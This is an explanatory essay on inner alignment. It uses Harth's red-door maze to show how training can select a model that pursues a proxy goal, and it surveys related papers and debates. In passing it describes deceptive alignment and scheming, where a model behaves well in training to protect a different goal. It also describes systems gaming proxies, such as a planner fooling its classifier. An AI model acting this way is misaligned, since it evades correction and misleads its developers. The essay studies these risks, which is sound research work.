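# The red-door maze and why a trained model may pursue a proxy objective

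## What is the red-door maze?

The red-door maze is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A program is trained to solve mazes that all have red doors along the route to the exit, and it learns to search for red doors instead of the exit. Nobody would notice on the training mazes, because the program still finds the right route quickly. In a maze where the red doors are elsewhere, the program searches for them and goes the wrong way.

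Rafael Harth used the maze in *Inner Alignment* (2020) to explain an argument that *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) makes at greater length. The argument is that training may produce a program that itself pursues a goal, and that this goal may differ from the one the developers trained it for. Harth grants that the example is contrived and uses it only to illustrate the problem.

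### Training as selection

Developers of a modern machine-learning system choose a task, a space of candidate programs and a score, then run a search procedure to find a candidate that scores well, rather than writing the system's rules by hand. Each candidate is called a *model*. In practice, the candidates are the possible settings of a neural network's numerical weights, and there are far too many to try one by one. The usual search procedure, stochastic gradient descent, starts from a model that probably scores badly and repeatedly moves to a similar model that should score slightly better. When the search stops, the developers keep the model it has reached, which is not guaranteed to be the best in the space.

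The score measures how well a model performs, not the rule it uses. Harth's first example is a program that has to recognise cats, trained on pictures in which all the cats happen to be white. A model with the rule "something white with four legs" does well on those pictures, and the developer, who can see the score but not the rule, has no sign of a problem until the model is shown a black cat.

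The *training objective*, also called the base objective in the literature, is the score by which training selects a model. For the maze program, Harth sets it as finding a shortest path through the maze as quickly as possible.

A *learned optimiser* is a trained model that itself searches among possible plans or outputs for those that score well by some internal criterion. Hubinger and colleagues coined the name "mesa-optimizer" for such a model because its search runs one level below the search that training carries out, and they took "mesa" to be Greek for "below".

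The *learned objective*, or mesa-objective, is the criterion a learned optimiser uses in its own search. It is whatever criterion happened to correlate with good scores in training, not one a programmer wrote down.

Whether a model is a learned optimiser depends on how it works inside, not just on how good its results are. The 2019 paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does no searching itself, since its designer did that. The white-cat model is closer to the bottle cap than to an optimiser because it applies a fixed rule to each picture. Harth therefore switches from cats to mazes, because a program can solve a maze by running a search, and we can then ask what the search is for.

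*Depth-first search* is one of two search methods relevant here. It follows one route to its end, then returns to the most recent untried turning and continues from there. In a maze, this is much like walking with one hand on the wall.

*Breadth-first search* checks cells in order of their distance from the start, so the first route it finds to its target is a shortest one.

### Harth's example

The task is to take any solvable maze and output a route from the entry to the exit. But in every training maze, the exit is a red door, and the shortest path from the entry to the exit passes through all the other red doors.

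Most models in the space do nothing sensible with a maze, but Harth compares two that do. The first searches depth-first for the exit, then discards the dead ends and outputs the remaining path. In a tree maze (a maze without loops, so that exactly one path joins any two cells), that path must be the shortest. Harth assumes that both models always find the shortest path, but for this model the assumption is safe only if the mazes have no loops. In a maze with loops, depth-first search may find a longer route first.

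The second model searches breadth-first for the nearest red door. When it reaches one, it discards the other passages it had begun to explore and starts a new search from that door. In a loop-free training maze, every door lies on the single path to the exit, so the nearest door still ahead is always the next one on that path. The exit is also a red door, so the last search ends there. Together, the routes between doors form the shortest path through the maze.

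The two models thus output the same route, but the door-seeking model outputs it sooner. In the maze that Harth draws, it gets from the first door to the second without exploring the lower-left part, where the exit-seeking model spends time on dead ends. This gain comes from the doors, because breadth-first search has no general advantage over depth-first search. Without a door to cut the search short, it would rule out the lower-left part only much later. How much time the doors save depends on the maze, because a depth-first search that happens to take every correct turn wastes none.

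Since the training objective rewards speed, the door-seeking model gets the higher score, and a procedure that selects by score will favour it. The developer can't see inside either model, only that one performs better, and so has no reason to object.

Both models are learned optimisers with different learned objectives. The first searches for a path to the exit, and the second repeatedly searches for the shortest path to the next red door. Red doors are here a *proxy*, something that correlates with the training objective in the training data but differs from it. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *pseudo-alignment* when the learned objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not on other data. They distinguish *inner alignment*, the problem of making the two objectives match, from outer alignment, the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what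 the developers intend. Harth's developers made no outer alignment mistake, since they want short routes quickly and gave high scores for finding them quickly.

Suppose the developers use the door-seeking model on mazes in general. The *training distribution*, the range of cases from which the training examples came, contained only mazes with helpful doors. The new mazes are different, and such a difference between training and use is called a *distribution shift*. Harth says the model would perform poorly if the new mazes have no red doors or have them off the path to the exit. The model would fail differently in each case.

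The first case is a maze with no red doors, whose exit is a plain opening. The search spreads out from the entry, checking each cell for something red. It passes over the exit like any other cell because the model's criterion doesn't distinguish the exit. After covering the whole maze, it has found no red door, so it has no route to output. Breadth-first search normally records how it reached each cell, so the model has in effect worked out the shortest path to the exit, but it never outputs that path.

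A maze can also have a red door at the end of a dead end. Suppose the next door on the true route is 12 cells ahead, and a side passage branches off after 3 cells and runs 5 cells to a red door at its end. The search reaches the dead-end door first, at a distance of 8 cells, so the route goes down the dead end and the model discards everything else it had explored. The next search then has to lead back 5 cells to the junction and 9 more to the true door, so the model travels 22 cells instead of 12.

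A misleading door farther away than the true one can also send the model the wrong way. Once the model reaches the true door, the misleading door behind it may be closer than the next true door ahead, so the model turns back. It still gets out eventually if the exit is red, though by a bad route. If the exit is a plain opening, no search ever ends there, and the model goes from one red door to another until none are left.

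The model still searches as well as it did in training, each time finding the shortest path to the nearest red door it has not yet visited. Hubinger and colleagues identify the dangerous case as a system whose "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". A model that broke down in unfamiliar mazes would be useless, but it would not be competently carrying out some other task. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* notes that the alignment literature also calls failures of inner alignment *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that a model that did well in training competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

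### The red object and the green arrow

Two other mazes appear in the same literature, and both are easy to mix up with Harth's. One comes from the 2019 paper itself and even has red doors in it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward. Its task is to reach a door, and all the doors in training happen to be red. The reward is

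$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reaches a door, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

As long as doors are the only red things in the training mazes, this reward always equals another one:

$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reaches something red, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The agent is tested in mazes where the doors are blue and some objects that aren't doors are red. It might reliably go to the blue doors, which would mean its objective has carried over as intended, or to the red objects, which would be pseudo-alignment. It might also fail to cope with the new mazes at all, a possibility mentioned in a footnote.

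The other maze has a green arrow. Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's first author, described it in a 2021 episode of AXRP, Daniel Filan's interview podcast on AI safety research. The developers train a model on fairly small mazes with a green arrow at the end of each, and reward it for getting there. Then they give it larger mazes with the arrow at a random place in the middle. If the model cannot solve larger mazes, the developers learn nothing about its goal. If it can, it will go either to the end or to the arrow. They could not have predicted which from its behaviour in training, because the arrow was always at the end.

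The red paint and the green arrow are both exactly where the goal is, so an agent seeking red things and an agent seeking the door take the same route and collect the same reward. If training produces the agent that seeks red things, the cause must be what Hubinger calls the inductive biases of the training process, rather than a difference in reward. These biases are tendencies to favor some models over others that perform equally well.

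Harth's doors do not just coincide with the goal. They stand at intervals along the route and break one long search into several short ones, so the model that seeks them has less work to do. Writing $S$ for the score in training, the 2019 example has

$$S(\text{seek red things}) = S(\text{seek doors}),$$

whereas Harth's has

$$S(\text{seek the next red door}) > S(\text{seek the exit}),$$

provided that the doors do save time and that the score counts time. Paint the doors in the 2019 mazes some other colour and an agent that seeks doors has exactly as far to walk as before. Take the doors out of Harth's mazes and the second model loses the one thing that made it faster.

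Detecting red may also take a network slightly less computation than detecting the shape of a door. The 2019 example does not depend on this, though, and its reward has no term for computation. The little evidence there is suggests that the preference for colour is accidental. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, a study of over 1,000 agents trained in a simplified maze, attributes the agents' preference for colour to an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

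Elsewhere in the paper, Hubinger and colleagues make the argument that Harth's doors illustrate, but without a maze. They suggest that training can do part of a model's work in advance by determining which proxies lead to a good score. The model then only has to pursue those proxies, without working out each time what the training objective requires.

The difference between the two kinds of proxy matters once the training data contain a few exceptions. A single maze with a blue door is enough to break the tie between seeking red things and seeking doors in favour of doors. But a handful of mazes with misleading red doors might not be enough for training to replace Harth's second model, because it can lose time on those few and still come out ahead over the whole training set.

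## Why can training scores not tell a proxy from the intended objective?

A maze with a misleading red door counts against the door-seeking model only because the model takes a worse route through it. At no point does training compare the model's objective with the one the developers had in mind. Hubinger and colleagues express this as two maximisations, one nested in the other:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where}$$

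$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big).$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy those weights produce, which is the rule that maps the model's observations to its actions. The upper line describes training, which searches for the weights whose policy does best by the training objective, $O_{\text{base}}$. The lower line describes the model, which follows whichever policy does best by its learned objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$.

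The learned objective appears only in the lower line, so it can affect the score only through the policy. Two settings of the weights with different learned objectives get the same score if they lead to the same policy on every training maze.

Both lines are idealised, since real models don't find the best policy and real training doesn't find the best weights. These imperfections don't help the developers, because the score still depends only on results, and in Harth's maze the model with the unintended objective gets better results.

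You can't even tell from training results whether a model has an objective. On AXRP, Hubinger pointed out that a model that searches by some criterion and a model that follows rules of thumb can perform identically in training but behave very differently elsewhere.

### The button and the lamp

Training data often contain too little information to single out one objective, a problem that Hubinger and colleagues call *unidentifiability*. They also describe a case where the data contain enough information but training fails to use it.

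In one example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns the lamp on. The reward depends only on the lamp. One model maximises lamp light and another maximises button presses. Both press the button as often as they can, so both get the same reward.

Anyone reading the training log could still work out the right objective. The reward comes ten seconds after each press, just as the lamp lights, so it must come from the lamp. Selection by score does not use this information, because knowing where the reward comes from would not change what either model does.

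Developers could use the delay by training one part of the system to predict the reward and having a hand-written search procedure act on the predictions. A predictor that expects the reward at the moment of the press is ten seconds early every time, so training would correct it even though its mistake would have led to good behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a design like this, but they add that the training data still don't fully determine what the predictor will expect in new situations. For example, the log contains no evidence about whether a photograph of a lit lamp would earn reward.

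The other remedy is to change the environment. If the developers disconnect the button and install a wall switch, a lamp-seeking model that finds the switch earns reward and the button-pressing model earns none. This works for any two objectives, but only if somebody has thought to separate them.

In a related result, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. Their running example is an AI weather reporter that reads measurements such as temperature and rainfall and answers questions, including whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. An honest agent gives its own best guess, while another agent gives whatever answer its evaluators would mark as true. Both can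 score perfectly as long as the evaluators make no mistakes.

This theorem covers only strategies that are indifferent between equally capable agents, so it may not apply to a method that inspects a model's internals. It also doesn't establish how likely a strategy is to produce the honest agent. A strategy that did so 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent with the theorem, as would one that never did.

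### Which way the causation runs

A proxy has to be connected to the training objective somehow, or pursuing it would not raise the score. Hubinger and colleagues sort these connections by drawing a causal graph of the training environment, in which an arrow means that more of one thing causes more of another:

$$\text{side-effect alignment:}\quad O_{\text{mesa}} \rightarrow O_{\text{base}}$$

$$\text{instrumental alignment:}\quad O_{\text{base}} \rightarrow O_{\text{mesa}}$$

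$$\text{general case:}\quad O_{\text{mesa}} \leftarrow X \rightarrow O_{\text{base}}$$

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. The robot is side-effect aligned because sweeping makes floors clean. If it has a way to scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will do so, because it can then sweep again.

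A robot whose objective is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner is instrumentally aligned. In training, it cleans the floor because that is the easiest way to get dust. But when it comes across a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil.

In the general case, some third thing, $X$, increases both the proxy and the intended objective. The red doors in the 2019 paper's maze are an example. Moving to a cell with a red door brings the agent both to a door and to something red, and neither of those causes the other.

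Harth's red-door model is side-effect aligned. It searches for the next red door, and going from door to door brings it to the exit because of where the doors stand. The button-pressing model is also side-effect aligned, since its presses light the lamp.

One example of an instrumentally aligned maze solver would be a model whose objective is to reach daylight, trained in mazes where the only daylight is outside. It would search for the exit to reach daylight, but in a new maze with a skylight in the middle, it would head for the skylight instead.

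The word "instrumental" causes confusion here. It is natural to say that seeking red doors was instrumentally useful in training, meaning that it helped the model to a good score. Instrumental alignment in the paper's sense is something else: the model pursues the *training objective* as a means to its own. Harth's second model never searches for the exit as such. (Harth's post also uses "proxy alignment" in a sense of its own, for a model whose objective is a pointer to its internal picture of the training objective.)

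Besides proxy alignment, the paper lists two other forms of pseudo-alignment. In approximate alignment, the network can represent the training objective only roughly. In suboptimality alignment, the model does well because of a mistake. The paper's example is a robot that aims to minimise the amount of stuff in existence and cleans a room because it falsely believes this destroys the dirt. The robot could go wrong just by learning more about dirt, even if nothing in the room changed.

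A model is *deceptively aligned* if its own objective differs from the training objective and it temporarily pursues the training objective to keep training from changing its own. The door-seeking model is not deceptively aligned, because it heads for red doors in every maze and doesn't need to know that training exists.

### Are most of the objectives that fit the wrong ones?

A training score can fail to separate two objectives. Hubinger and colleagues go further and conclude that "most mesa-optimizers that do well on the base objective will be pseudo-aligned", because there is one way to be pseudo-aligned for every objective that the training data don't rule out.

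Suppose training leaves out 20 kinds of situation, and in each of them an objective could favour either of two things. Then $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, objectives fit the training data, and only one of them is right in all 20 situations. This count doesn't measure how likely training is to find a wrong objective unless training is about equally likely to find each one.

Belrose and Pope (2024) attacked that step in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were responding to an argument that Joe Carlsmith set out in his report *Scheming AIs* about schemers, models that behave well in training so that they can pursue other aims later. The argument is that many different goals would lead a model to scheme and few would lead it to behave well for its own sake, so training will probably produce a schemer. The 2019 paper's argument is about pseudo-alignment in general, but it has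 the same form.

Belrose and Pope rely mainly on a parallel argument that reaches a false conclusion. It concerns a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100,000,000 possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about $10^{430{,}100{,}828}$ ways to assign a sum to every pair. The network trained on 992 problems. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ of the assignments get all 992 right, and the share of those that also get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. By this count, the network should fail on nearly every new problem, but such networks do learn to add.

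Networks that fit the training data but fail on new data do exist. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. The resulting "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training set and no better than chance on new examples. Their weights were often close to those of networks that ordinary training finds, so there are many bad solutions that ordinary training could reach but doesn't.

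Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when nothing is known to favour any of them. The answer it gives depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. There is no right answer unless one knows how the chord is drawn. The probability is 1/3 if "at random" means choosing two points on the circumference, 1/2 if it means choosing a point along a radius, and 1/4 if it means choosing the chord's midpoint inside the circle.

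One reply to Belrose and Pope's parody is that it should count settings of the network's weights, because training searches through those and many settings can compute the same function. Suppose a network has room for 1,000 bits. A short rule for addition that takes up 100 of them leaves 900 free, so $2^{900}$ settings implement it. A table of memorised answers that takes up 600 bits leaves only 400 free, so there are $2^{400}$ settings, even including every variation in what the network does on other inputs. Counted this way, networks that generalise far outnumber those that memorise, and the parody fails. Steven Byrnes argues in a review of the essay that counting and simplicity are therefore "two sides of the same coin", and that a count done properly can still favour unintended goals.

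There is some evidence for this way of counting. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated how much of the space of weights behaves almost exactly like a given trained network. For one small language model, the chance of picking such weights at random was about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. Networks that had overfitted and generalised badly occupied smaller regions than networks that generalised well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports a similar result for poisoned networks trained on two standard image datasets. Adding mislabelled examples equal to about 3% of the training data was enough to make the regions noticeably smaller. Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strongest version of the idea, that training amounts to sampling low-error networks in proportion to their volume, but they endorse weaker versions.

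These results offer little reassurance about red doors. The poisoned and overfitted networks fail on new examples of the same kind as their training examples, whereas the door-seeking model would solve any number of new mazes from its training distribution. It therefore generalises perfectly well in the sense that these experiments measure. Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance carries over well to test sets that look fairly different. But putting red doors at the dead ends is a larger change, because it reverses the cue that the model relies on.

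The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates goal misgeneralisation with an experiment in which an agent was trained on game levels where a coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. One reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay points out that putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem. A vast number of strange objectives would also fit those episodes, yet the agent learned none of them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training picks more or less blindly among the objectives that fit. The experiment also shows that training can settle on an unintended objective when nothing in the data rules it out.

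Belrose and Pope also argue that goals are the wrong thing to count. They favour the view that a goal is only a way of summarising behaviour, and that no further fact settles what a model is "really" after. They compare the worry about proxies to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots that are usually flies. Natural selection cannot favour one over the other, and they think this doesn't matter as long as frogs behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter.

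That last condition assumes away the problem. Whatever one thinks about goals, we still need to know whether a maze solver will walk into a dead end with a red door in it, which is a question about behaviour. One of Belrose and Pope's own examples shows the same difficulty. They imagine a hospital system that generates many surgical plans and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that such a system wouldn't scheme, even if it had an enormous number of plans to choose from, but would find plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They may well be right about scheming, but the system would still be satisfying a proxy while failing at the intended objective.

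In a reply to comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, its author allows that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train systems. The author points out that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. Byrnes defends counting for advanced systems that might scheme, but he concedes that it is negligible evidence if scheming is ruled out, and he thinks scheming was far beyond the agents in the coin experiment.

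The 2019 paper's "most" therefore fairly describes the objectives that fit the training scores, but it is unsupported as a prediction of what training produces. Harth's argument doesn't need that prediction because it compares only two particular models.

### Training on the cases to come

An obvious remedy is to train the model on the mazes it will meet. On AXRP, Filan asked Hubinger why this wouldn't solve the problem, since learning theory has theorems, called generalisation bounds, that limit how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples.

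Hubinger answered that these bounds usually assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones, which is never quite true in practice. Conditions change in ways nobody anticipated, and at the very least the date is later. Developers can try to guess how the cases will vary and train on those variations, but they may miss some. He added that deceptive alignment becomes a particular concern once such training has removed the simple proxies, because a deceptively aligned model would also do well on the extra cases.

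Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, start from the same limitation and try to extend the theory. They replace the single score with a collection of requirements. Each requirement $t$ has its own loss function (a measure of error), its own distribution of cases and a threshold $\tau_t$ for acceptable loss. Write $r_t(h)$ for the average loss of a model $h$ on the cases that belong to $t$. The aim is to find a model that minimises the probability of failing a requirement drawn from the whole population $\mathcal{T}$ of requirements:

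$$\Pr_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big(r_t(h) > \tau_t\big).$$

The maze solver might have to meet one requirement for finding short routes quickly in ordinary mazes and another for doing so in mazes where a red door stands at a dead end. If each requirement has its own threshold, extra speed in ordinary mazes gets no further credit once the first is met. That speed can no longer make up for detours in the misleading mazes, so the door-seeking model fails the second requirement.

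Developers would then test the model on requirements they had kept out of training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how many such tests are enough to estimate the gap between a model's performance on the training requirements and on the whole population. They measure performance as the average squared excess of each loss over its threshold, with both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To estimate this gap to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, the simpler of their two methods needs 3,506 fresh requirements and 70,120 fresh examples.

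Writing thousands of independent requirements by hand is a lot of work. The guarantee also covers only the population the requirements are drawn from. If none of those requirements involves a red door at a dead end, the door-seeking model passes every test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people intend.

Another proposal is to keep training the model while it is in use, so that it learns from each new maze. Hubinger replied that this changes less than it seems to, because each new case is still a small deployment that follows all the training so far. The model has to act on it before it can be corrected. If the next maze has a red door at a dead end, the door-seeking model will walk in, and only then can an update make it less likely to do so again.

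That is good enough for a maze solver, because a wrong turn adds only a few cells to its path. Hubinger is concerned about mistakes that nobody can undo. He borrows an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, in which society has put models in charge of many different things. One model starts optimising for the wrong thing, which puts the others in situations unlike those in their training, and they fail in turn until people can no longer correct them.

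## Why might training favour the proxy?

Counting the objectives that fit the training data does not predict which of them training will find. Hubinger and colleagues give three other reasons to expect proxies. A proxy can require less computation each time the model runs, it can take less information to encode, and training that improves a model in small steps can reach it earlier. Harth's maze illustrates the first reason, but the other two hardly apply to it.

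### Work done in advance

A model whose objective is exactly the training objective has to work out, in each new situation, how the things it can affect relate to that objective. This may take a lot of computation, and mistakes lead to bad choices. A model with a good proxy can skip this step and use the computation to plan better.

Hubinger and colleagues compare this to human evolution, which they treat as a training process whose objective is inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, directly or through relatives. Humans mostly pursue other things, such as food, company and freedom from pain, which went together with fitness among our ancestors. A child who stubs a toe takes more care because it hurts, whereas a child who cared only about spreading its genes would first have to realise that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing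 twenty years later. Harth concludes in *Inner Alignment* that the child who avoids pain has the wrong objective but does better than the child with the right one, even by evolution's standard.

Harth also points out that a simple objective can still pose this problem. Genetic fitness is quite simple to define, but it is very hard to compute how a given action will affect it.

A proxy is useful only if its connection to the training objective is fairly stable. Training can still favour a proxy that is sometimes wrong if the computation it frees improves the model's plans enough to outweigh the errors. Hubinger and colleagues expect more pressure towards proxies in complex environments, where there is more to work out and more proxies to choose from.

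The maze fits this account only in part. A maze solver whose objective is to reach the exit doesn't have to infer what that objective requires, as the child does. It can recognise the exit when it gets there, but it still has to find the way. Training has already captured the fact that the way leads past the doors, so aiming for the doors reduces the amount of search the model has to do, rather than the amount of inference.

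Evolution has produced capable optimisers with a different objective from the one it selects for, so we know that a selection process can do this. That is little evidence of how often neural network training will do the same. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Harth adds that evolution works by keeping random mutations that do well, whereas gradient descent adjusts the model in the direction that should improve its score, which Harth thinks is a billion times more efficient. A more efficient process might find the intended objective where evolution didn't, or it might just find good proxies sooner, and the stubbed toe example doesn't help us decide which is more likely.

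### Shorter objectives

Many proxies agree with the training objective on the training data, and at least one of them is likely to have a shorter description than the training objective. If training favours models with short descriptions, this gives proxies an advantage.

This argument also starts from the number of proxies, but it does not assume that training is equally likely to find each one. It requires only one proxy with a short description and a preference for short descriptions strong enough to affect which objective the model learns. Hubinger and colleagues think almost any training process would have some such preference.

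They expect the difference in length to be especially large when a model's inputs reveal little about the training objective. Early humans could not infer from their senses that DNA exists. To aim at genetic fitness, they would have needed genomes that encoded a model of DNA and of everything that affects its spread. Pain and food are directly connected to sensory input, so a genome can specify them briefly.

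This part of the comparison applies poorly to neural networks. Evolution has to specify a whole brain through the limited information in a genome, but training sets a network's weights directly, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge. A network may also come to represent the training objective as part of its model of the world. Harth notes that the network's own objective could then be a pointer to that representation, and that a pointer can typically be a single number. Such a network might need hardly more information to adopt the intended objective than to adopt a proxy.

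In the maze, neither objective is obviously shorter than the other. A model needs a way to recognise either a red door or an exit, and both are simple.

### Simpler parts first

Gradient descent changes each weight in whatever direction improves the score, given the current values of all the other weights. A component that is useful only in combination with others does not improve the score until those others exist. Hubinger and colleagues infer that components with few dependencies will tend to develop first.

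Suppose a model can do well only by way of some proxy, as a human has to eat in order to reproduce. To pursue the proxy, it must know how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the training objective, it must know this and also how the proxy affects the training objective. A toy score shows the consequence. Let $a$ be how good the model is at bringing about the proxy, and let $b$ be how good it is at telling when the proxy fails to serve the training objective:

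$$S = a + k\,a\,b.$$

Here $k$ reflects how often the proxy fails in training. The benefit of improving each skill a little is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a} = 1 + kb, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial b} = ka.$$

When training begins, both skills are at zero. Improving $a$ raises the score, but improving $b$ does not, because a model that can't achieve the proxy scores no higher for recognising its exceptions. As $a$ grows, improving $b$ starts to raise the score too, unless the proxy never fails in training. In that case $k$ is zero, and training doesn't reward learning anything beyond the proxy.

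Hubinger and colleagues conclude only that learned optimisers might start with proxies and possibly become better aligned later. They also say that the argument works only if the model's computation divides neatly into such parts, which it doesn't in the maze. A model can search for the exit without any notion of red doors, and it needs the same skills to recognise either target and find a path to it. The order of development therefore gives no clear reason to expect the door-seeking model first.

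### A time penalty cuts both ways

Harth's training objective rewards speed. This might look like a safeguard against learned optimisers, since searching takes time and following a fixed rule is usually quicker. Hubinger and colleagues have a simple model of the choice between the two. Training has $P$ bits of optimisation power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. The environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which calls for a different policy. It costs $f(x)$ bits to produce a model that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself, and training divides what is left among the $N$ situations. In each situation, the total optimisation power is then

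$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

If $f$ gets steeper as $x$ grows, this total is greatest where $f'(x) = N$. More varied environments therefore favour more search by the model, because a search procedure is useful in every situation, while a fixed rule is useful in only one.

The model has no charge for computing time, but we can add one. If each bit of searching costs the equivalent of $\lambda$ bits in the score, the best amount of search is where

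$$f'(x) = N(1 - \lambda).$$

The right-hand side is now smaller, so the model should search less, and at $\lambda = 1$ it should not search at all. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can be a learned optimiser.

But they call a time penalty a "double-edged sword", because it also affects which learned optimisers do best if they arise despite the penalty. Working out what the training objective requires takes time, so a time penalty can favour a model that pursues a proxy, even if that model would do worse when judged on results alone.

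This second effect occurs in Harth's maze, where both models are learned optimisers and only the reward for speed distinguishes them.

The pressure towards proxies can exist even when developers don't score speed. An ordinary network has to finish its computation by the time it produces its output, which Hubinger and colleagues count as an implicit time penalty. A network with memory can carry intermediate results from one step to the next, which relaxes the limit. Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to make learned optimisers more likely. By the same reasoning, it should reduce the pressure towards proxies.

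### When a different reward scores better

It may seem odd that an agent could do better by one measure if it pursues another. Researchers in reinforcement learning had studied this possibility formally a decade before the 2019 paper. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguished the reward that an agent learns from, which is internal to it, from the measure that determines how well it has done. They then looked for the internal reward that leads to the best results by the outside measure:

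$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big], \qquad h \sim \langle G(R), M \rangle.$$

The agent $G(R)$ has a fixed design $G$ and learns from the internal reward $R$. It acts in the environment $M$, and $h$ is the history of what happens there. $F$ is the outside measure. The problem is nested in the same way as the 2019 paper's two maximisations.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, simulated agents lived for 75,000 time steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent's fitness went up by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 internal rewards that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty.

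The best internal reward penalised thirst. A hungry agent received −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. Every internal reward that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, and some rewards favoured drinking so strongly that agents didn't eat often enough.

An agent rewarded only for eating could, in principle, have learned that water leads to food. The penalty for thirst made learning this unnecessary, because the connection was the same in every environment. The agent still had to learn where the water was, because that varied.

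Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argued that a different reward can be useful because it compensates for an agent's limitations. One limitation they tested was how far ahead an agent can plan.

The environment was a three-by-three grid with walls between the rows, so each row formed a dead-end corridor. A worm appeared at the end of one corridor, and when the agent ate it, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward was 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise. The agent could see the worm, but from some positions a plan had to cover eight steps to include eating it.

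When an agent that plans four steps ahead is more than four steps from the worm, none of its plans earn reward. All its options then look equally worthless, so it picks one at random. The designer's reward is the right goal, but it can't guide this agent from that distance.

Sorg and colleagues added an internal reward for taking actions the agent had not recently taken from the same position. The agent could plan for this reward even when the worm was out of range, so it explored systematically until the worm came within reach. At intermediate planning depths, the best internal reward helped a lot, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead with the designer's reward. It made no difference to agents that didn't plan at all or that planned eight or more steps ahead.

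In a second experiment, the agent could plan as far ahead as it liked but could see the worm only when it was in the same cell. It also had no memory of where it had already looked. Sorg and colleagues compared it with an agent that moved at random and with one that kept track of where the worm might be:

| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 |
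| Designer's reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 |
| Best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 |
| Keeps track of possible worm locations | – | – | 0.1153 |

Over 200,000 steps, the agent with the designer's reward ate fewer than two worms on average, and the agent with the best internal reward ate about 14,900. That internal reward gave much more weight to novelty than to eating, though the designer cared only about eating.

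Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limitations would gain nothing from a different reward. If so, the pressure towards proxies depends on how hard a task is relative to what the model can compute. Larger models would face less of this pressure on the same task, but developers tend to give them harder tasks.

The researchers in these experiments searched for the best reward from outside the agent. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that instead improves the internal reward by gradient ascent while the agent is running. So gradient-based training can find useful internal rewards, at least in an agent designed with a reward that training can adjust. This does not show whether an ordinary network would develop anything like an internal reward.

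### Could the model keep the exit as its goal?

Harth's example compares a model that ignores the red doors with one that pursues only the doors. A serious objection is that a maze solver could treat each door as a subgoal while keeping the exit as its final goal, much as a driver follows signs for towns on the way to a city and looks for another way if the signs run out. Such a solver would get nearly all the time savings that the doors offer, and it would still look for the exit in a maze without red doors.

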